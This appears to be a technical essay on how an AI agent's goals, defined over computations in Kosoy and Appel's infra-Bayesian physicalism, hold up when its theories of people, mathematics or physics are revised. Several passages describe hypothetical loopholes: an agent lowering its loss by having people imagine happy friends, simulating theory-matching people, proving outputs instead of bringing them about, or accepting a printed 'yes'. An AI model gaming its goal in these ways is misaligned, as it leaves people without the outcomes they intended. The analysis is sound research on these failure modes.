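In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky advises that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. He imagines people who want the world to be warm and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should conclude that warm things consist of fast-moving particles and go on preferring summer to winter, rather than conclude that nothing is really warm and that their goal was an illusion.

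Yudkowsky compares three agents. One has feelings about warmth but is confused about what they refer to, one has erased those feelings, and one values the motion of particles as heat. The last two are both consistent, so the confused agent can't choose between them by seeking consistency. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuitions the confused agent still has, since it does not seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

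The advice has a limit when the original belief was false. Suppose people had thought heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that they valued caloric. Yudkowsky suggests going back to their feelings about warmth and asking what those respond to, rather than looking for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. He says the same of someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. The LessWrong wiki similarly describes a former believer as having to reconstruct a set of preferences to fit the new view of the world.

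It is less clear how much to discard, and the Arbital article leaves this open. A belief in private property can probably survive the discovery that our bodies constantly exchange atoms with the air, because it never depended on a mistake about atoms. But some good principles grew out of what the article treats as factual mistakes. Christian beliefs about souls that God created equal were important to the movement against slavery, so a rule that discarded everything with a mistaken origin might discard some of our best values.

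### If the theory of people is wrong

Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values rest on an implicit "theory of people", which could also be false or only approximate. A loss function based on that theory would check whether the world runs programs that simulate people as the theory describes them. Suppose the theory treats feeling pain and minding it as a single quantity. After certain brain injuries, some patients say they feel pain but it doesn't bother them, so the theory is not exactly right about human brains. If nobody's brain runs the theory's programs, the loss function gives a world full of happy people the same loss as an empty one.

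The theory's programs might still run in the minds of people who use the theory to predict each other. On Kosoy and Appel's definition, it doesn't matter where a program runs. An agent could then do better by getting people to imagine happy friends in great detail than by making their friends happy. Whether this would work depends on how the brain represents other people, and nobody knows that in enough detail to say.

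People use the theory successfully every day, but that doesn't show it is nearly right. Nobody predicts other people with 99% accuracy, and in the lamp example even that was not enough for 69 programs. The theory would have to be coarse or incomplete, and the more it left open, the more easily something that was not a person could satisfy it.

One commenter on Dai's post argued instead that our preferences were about the real world all along, because the world produces a person's everyday model by a definite process and the person judges what is in the model by another. Together, these processes already assign values to states of the world. This argument doesn't need a true theory of people, because some process produces even a mistaken model. But a convincing robot could produce the same everyday model as a happy friend, and would then wrongly receive the same value.

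Yudkowsky's advice seems closest to what people would want, but it is meant for agents that still have feelings to go back to. An agent with a fixed loss function has only the theory its designers wrote down. Someone would have to replace that theory to rescue the goal, and the computational approach was supposed to make such changes unnecessary.

The designers could write several theories of people, in case one is false, and average the losses. Suppose they give everyday psychology a weight of 0.7 and a theory based on neuroscience 0.3. If nothing fits the first theory, it adds 0.7 to the loss of every policy, so the agent ranks its policies by the second. (Taking the higher of the two losses, which might suit competing definitions of diamond, would make every policy equally bad.) But the agent could reduce the 0.7 by simulating people who behave exactly as everyday psychology predicts.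 The false theory would keep its weight of 0.7 until someone decided it was false and removed it.

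## When beliefs about computation are themselves revised

According to premise 3, the set of possible facts about computations does not change when the agent's theory of physics does. Kosoy and Appel make this true by fixing the list of programs before the agent starts. But an agent can also revise its beliefs about computation. It might realize that its list left out an important program, prove a theorem about a program on the list, or discover that physics allows machines more powerful than any ordinary computer.

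### Programs missing from the list

Adding a program to the list changes Γ, and with it the domain of the loss function. If the agent's hypothesis already determines the new program's output from the outputs of the listed programs, adding it makes no difference, so the agent can safely leave it off. Suppose the list contains programs P and Q, which each output 0 or 1, and the agent considers adding a program that outputs 1 only if P and Q both do. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent gets the same result whether it adds this program before the bridge transform or works out its output afterwards. If it is manifest that P outputs 0, it is also manifest that the new program outputs 0, even if nothing in the world depends on Q.

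If an agent's list of programs omits one whose output the others don't determine, the agent can miss a connection between the world and its goal. Suppose the agent wants the world to run P, and a lamp is on exactly when P and Q have different outputs. If Q is not on the list, the lamp could be on or off for either output of P, so nothing seems to depend on P and the worst-case loss is 1. Once the agent adds Q, it can see that the lamp's state and Q's output together determine P's output, and the loss falls to 0.

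An agent can ignore extra programs, treat their outputs as part of the physical state, or treat the programs as computations. Kosoy and Appel prove that each option is at least as informative as the one before it, so adding programs never raises the loss of a goal about the original ones.

This guarantee depends on how the agent applies its old loss function to the longer list. If the lamp is on, α contains two possibilities for the outputs of P and Q, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The theorem fills in Q's true output. If that is 1, only P = 0 remains, so P counts as running. The agent could instead keep every output of P that appears anywhere in α. Both 0 and 1 appear, so P would not count as running and the loss would still be 1. This second rule seems at least as natural, because the lamp shows only that the two outputs differ. The original goal doesn't determine which rule to use, since its designers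 wrote it for a list without Q. De Blanc's agent had a similar difficulty when "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" became different places.

The theorem also covers only the original bridge transform. If its rule is applied to Ogren's conservative version, an agent that wants P not to run has a loss of 0 before it notices Q and 1 afterwards. Neither version assigns a value to the new programs. If an agent has preferences about red and green rooms and its list grows to include its decisions in a blue room, someone still has to decide how much blue rooms matter.

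Designers could avoid all this by listing every program from the start. Kosoy and Appel assumed a finite list for simplicity, and Kosoy later worked on infinite ones. She first thought the bridge transform would need only a notion of closeness between computational universes, but this ran into problems. The structure she proposed in 2023 also restricts how one list can translate into another, so each program on either list connects to only finitely many on the other. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren expects the theory to extend smoothly to infinite lists.

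### Learning a mathematical fact

A program counts as running whenever the agent is certain of its output, as with 2 + 2, because α can contain only computational universes that the hypothesis allows. For the lamp that is always on, the worst-case loss therefore falls from 1 to 0 once the agent learns the program's output, and it would be 0 even if the lamp were broken or missing.

This matters because an agent can often prove what a program will output without running it. If the agent had to run the program to become certain, it would matter less, since programs on its own computer already count. For example, a program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion one at a time, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer in a single step. An agent that wanted the world to perform the long addition could achieve its goal by using the formula.

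General laws make this problem worse. In the example of the single cell that flips at every step, the loss is 1 if the world makes only the two one-step facts manifest. Suppose the agent then learns that taking two steps is the same as taking one step twice. Kosoy and Appel prove that learning a mathematical fact removes from α every computational universe that violates it. The only one left has T₂(on) = on, so the loss falls to 0 although the cell has not changed.

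The glider goal is safe from this only while the agent does not know the rule. Even if the designers left the rule out of the initial hypotheses, a capable agent with a computer would probably find it, because it is short and true. The designers would need a way to let the agent use the rule for prediction without letting the rule affect the goal.

An agent that knew the output of every program on its list would have only one computational universe left. Every program would then count as running in every possible world, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one world to another. In the original theory, a goal about computations can therefore guide an agent only while it is ignorant of some of their results.

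### Whether manifest facts are objective

Kosoy and Appel worry that manifest facts might be subjective. A hypothesis describes what an agent knows, so if certainty makes a fact manifest, two agents with different knowledge could disagree about which computations the same world is running. This would be awkward for a theory meant to give no observer a special position.

They reply that the agent is itself part of the physical world. When it learns a fact, its memory records that fact, so the state of the world depends on the fact. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist should agree. They say only that there is "possibly" a sense in which manifest facts are objective, and they list a formal proof of agreement as future work.

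The reply works well for things an agent has correctly learned. It also fits their definition of running a program, which requires only that something physical depend on the output. By that definition, someone who writes down the sum of the first trillion numbers counts as having run the long addition, however they found the answer. But the reply does not cover mistakes. If a faulty proof convinces an agent that a program outputs 0 when it really outputs 1, the agent will treat the program as running. A second agent that knew the true output could inspect the first agent's memory and find no record of that output.

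Kosoy and Appel note that this matters when an AI is supposed to pursue a person's goal. Suppose a woman wants the world to run a certain program, and her AI proves what the output would be. The AI may now consider her goal achieved, while she does not because she hasn't seen the proof. The two should minimize the same loss, so they need to agree about which facts are manifest.

In Ogren's framework, a hypothesis that treats two outputs of a computation as compatible with the physical world must, by definition, allow that either could be correct. So Ogren's agents can't be certain of a result that nothing has computed, but they can have partial knowledge of it. For example, an agent can conclude that an experience would be unpleasant for someone without simulating that person in detail, and an agent that wanted to avoid causing suffering could use such conclusions to plan.

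### An agent that learns about computations

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism partly handles uncertainty about mathematics, and does so better if the agent also has a computer to experiment with. She calls this combination Turing reinforcement learning and describes it as the starting point for physicalism. She did not think that physicalism itself handles mathematical uncertainty any better.

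In later notes, Kosoy sets out what it would mean for such an agent to learn. An agent can't in general learn which theory of physics is true, because an experiment might do damage that it can never undo. It can learn about programs by running them, if it has plenty of computing power and can ignore the side effects of running them. Her agent therefore has a fixed prior about the physical world and learns only about computations. It has three parts:

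- The Simulator runs whatever programs it receives.
- The Learner chooses programs for the Simulator, studies the results and finally writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller runs that program and interacts with the outside world.

The Learner's beliefs about programs must fit the prior about physics. If the prior implies that nothing physical depends on a program, as with the lamp that is always on, then certainty that the program outputs 1 does not fit. The smallest belief that includes it and does fit is complete uncertainty, so the loss stays at 1, whereas in the original theory certainty would have brought it to 0. An agent can be certain only of outputs that its prior about physics would allow the world to record. This seems a better answer to the worry about subjectivity than the original reply, because the agent can't lower its loss just by being convinced of something.

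Kosoy's definition of learning ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, including any direct effect on the loss. Without this exception, an agent that cared about simulated people might refuse to run experiments it needed for learning. The exception also means that an agent gets no credit for simulating diamonds during training. But if a program on the Simulator contained a person in pain, the definition would ignore that too. Kosoy defends the exception by arguing that we should judge an agent by its decisions, not its internal thought processes.

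In the definition's basic form, the loss depends only on α and not on y, so the agent can't care about the output of a program that the world doesn't run. An agent that saw only a red room, for example, could not care whether it would have left a green one. Kosoy says that allowing such goals would require changes to the definition. Her notes describe what a good learner would achieve but do not prove that any algorithm achieves it.

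### Programs that always agree

Suppose an agent's list contains two programs that test whether the same large number is prime. One tries every divisor and the other uses a faster method. A computer runs the fast program and displays the answer, which the agent has not seen. The agent does not yet know that the two methods always agree, so as far as it can tell, nothing in the world depends on the slow program. When it proves that they agree, it removes from α every computational universe in which their outputs differ. Both programs then count as running. In Kosoy's later version of the framework, whenever two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs one exactly when it runs the other.

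For a question of arithmetic, this seems right. Someone who wants the world to contain the answer has no reason to care which method produced it. Goals about people are more difficult. Suppose one program simulates a patient's brain as a nurse asks whether she is comfortable, and outputs her answer, which is "yes". A second program just prints "yes". If the goal refers only to the answer, an agent that knows the outputs are the same can't prefer a comfortable patient to the printed word.

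Designers can separate the two programs by also listing the steps of the simulation, because the final answer does not usually determine the steps. Suppose the world makes only T₂(on) = on manifest, and the agent knows that two steps are the same as one step taken twice. The cell might have flipped twice or never flipped, so three computational universes remain in α and T₁(on) = off is not manifest. The loss is still 1, as it should be for a world that skipped the first step.

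The designers still have to decide which steps matter. Two simulations of the same brain might update its neurons in a different order and so produce different intermediate results, but few people would care. A list of required steps that is too detailed will exclude harmless variations like this, while one that is too coarse will accept the printed "yes".

### Programs that never finish

Every computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list, including programs that run forever. Designers can't always remove these, because no general method can identify them all. Ogren suggests interpreting the assigned output as a claim that if the program finishes, this will be its output. Nothing that happens can contradict this claim if the program never finishes. Kosoy's definition of learning does not require the agent to learn about these programs, since a hypothesis that gave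 a time limit for one would be false, and a hypothesis that gave no limit would take forever to test.

Goals are more exposed to this problem than predictions. Suppose one computer simulates a growing city forever and never returns a result, while another runs an empty loop. Neither program has an output for the goal to depend on, so the goal can't distinguish between them, although the city may be what the designers wanted. The designers can avoid this by listing programs that always finish, such as one that calculates the state of the city after a million steps. The glider construction already does this, because each of its programs calculates a fixed number of steps ahead.

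Trouble can also arise if the loss depends not only on α but also on y, the assignment of outputs. Suppose a program never finishes, and the loss is 0 if it outputs 1 and 1 if it outputs 0. The agent assumes the worst, and no evidence can change that assumption. Its goal has a value but is about something that doesn't exist, like the goal of finding a sister when one has none.

### If physics is not computable

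The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. It does not settle what other physical processes can compute. According to *physical computability theses*, a history of stronger claims about physical processes, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the thesis in 1985. In 1990, Itamar Pitowsky attributed to Stephen Wolfram another version, in which no physical process can compute a function that a Turing machine can't.

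These claims vary in strength. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three:

- Every physical aspect of every real system is computable.
- A Turing machine can simulate every physical system.
- Every function that a physical computing system computes is one that a Turing machine can compute.

It reports that nobody knows which of them are true, if any.

Goals defined in Kosoy and Appel's way could survive even if the two stronger claims are false. A laptop in a universe with uncomputable physics would still multiply numbers, and what its screen shows would still depend on the results. The agent's hypothesis can leave the uncomputable quantities open, so it doesn't need to include a program that simulates the whole universe. An infra-Bayesian agent can similarly leave open the odd-numbered bits in a sequence it only partly understands. A goal about ordinary programs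 would therefore still have a value.

A goal defined by computations would have the same problems as one based on a false theory if the things it was meant to be about were uncomputable. For example, if the behaviour of brains depended on a function that no program could calculate, no program would simulate people exactly, and designers could not fix a goal about people by finding a better program.

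*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that modern physics doesn't support Deutsch's principle, because physicists' models of nature are very incomplete and most are for artificial or highly idealized settings. It makes this argument against people who infer from the principle that a computer could simulate a brain. The incompleteness of the models is a good reason not to treat the principle as established, but it does not show that anything in nature is uncomputable.

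*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies to a different argument, which infers from undecidable statements in physics that no algorithm could simulate the universe. That argument works only if the universe must solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has shown that any physical process can do this. The paper attributes the lack of examples partly to the Church–Turing thesis, which is close to assuming that physics is computable. Still, the lack of any known example is some evidence for computable physics.

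An agent might never be able to confirm that physics had gone beyond Turing machines. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* mentions recent suggestions that the Church–Turing thesis is about whether we could confirm such a discovery. A contributor to LessWrong similarly argues that because our brains are no more powerful than Turing machines, we could never fully test a theory that something else was. But scientists accept many theories they cannot fully test. If a device correctly predicted which of a thousand difficult programs would finish, an agent would have some reason to take the device seriously, although it could directly confirm only the predictions that a program would finish.

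A deeper challenge to premise 3 is that the standard notion of computation may itself come from physics. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) quotes Deutsch's view that the laws of physics, not mathematics, give the computable functions their special status. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) takes a similar position and describes Zeno machines, which could complete infinitely many steps in finite time and compute more functions than Turing machines. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) notes that each physical theory has its own physical Church–Turing thesis, and that some of these may be true and others false. If Deutsch is right, the vocabulary of computations is fixed only across theories that allow the same computations.

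Kosoy has renamed her theory Formal Computational Realism, partly because it holds that a physical theory is meaningless without beliefs about computable mathematics. On this view, an agent needs the vocabulary of computations before it can state any physics. This would explain why the vocabulary stays fixed, but it doesn't show that physics can't go beyond that vocabulary.

Even if Deutsch is right, a wider notion of computation would disrupt the agent's goals less than a new theory of matter would. A Zeno machine can run every ordinary program, so the wider notion would include every computation in the old one. The agent would have to extend its loss function, as it does when it adds Q to a list that contains P. Kosoy and Appel's theorems about the bridge transform hold for any finite set Γ, whether or not its members assign outputs to programs, so designers could even include questions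 that no program can answer.

The old list's one defect would be that no universe on it could match a Zeno machine's report that a program never finishes. Every computational universe assigns that program an output, so the agent could only treat the report as unrelated to the program. Designers could prevent this by including "never finishes" among the possible outputs from the start.

Physics might also change how quickly machines can compute. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* notes that many researchers expect quantum computers to efficiently compute some functions that Turing machines cannot compute efficiently. Such a speedup would not affect the meaning of Kosoy and Appel's goals, because α doesn't record how long a computation takes. It could still change what an agent does, since a simulated diamond that would take too long to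 compute on an ordinary chip might be practical on a quantum computer.
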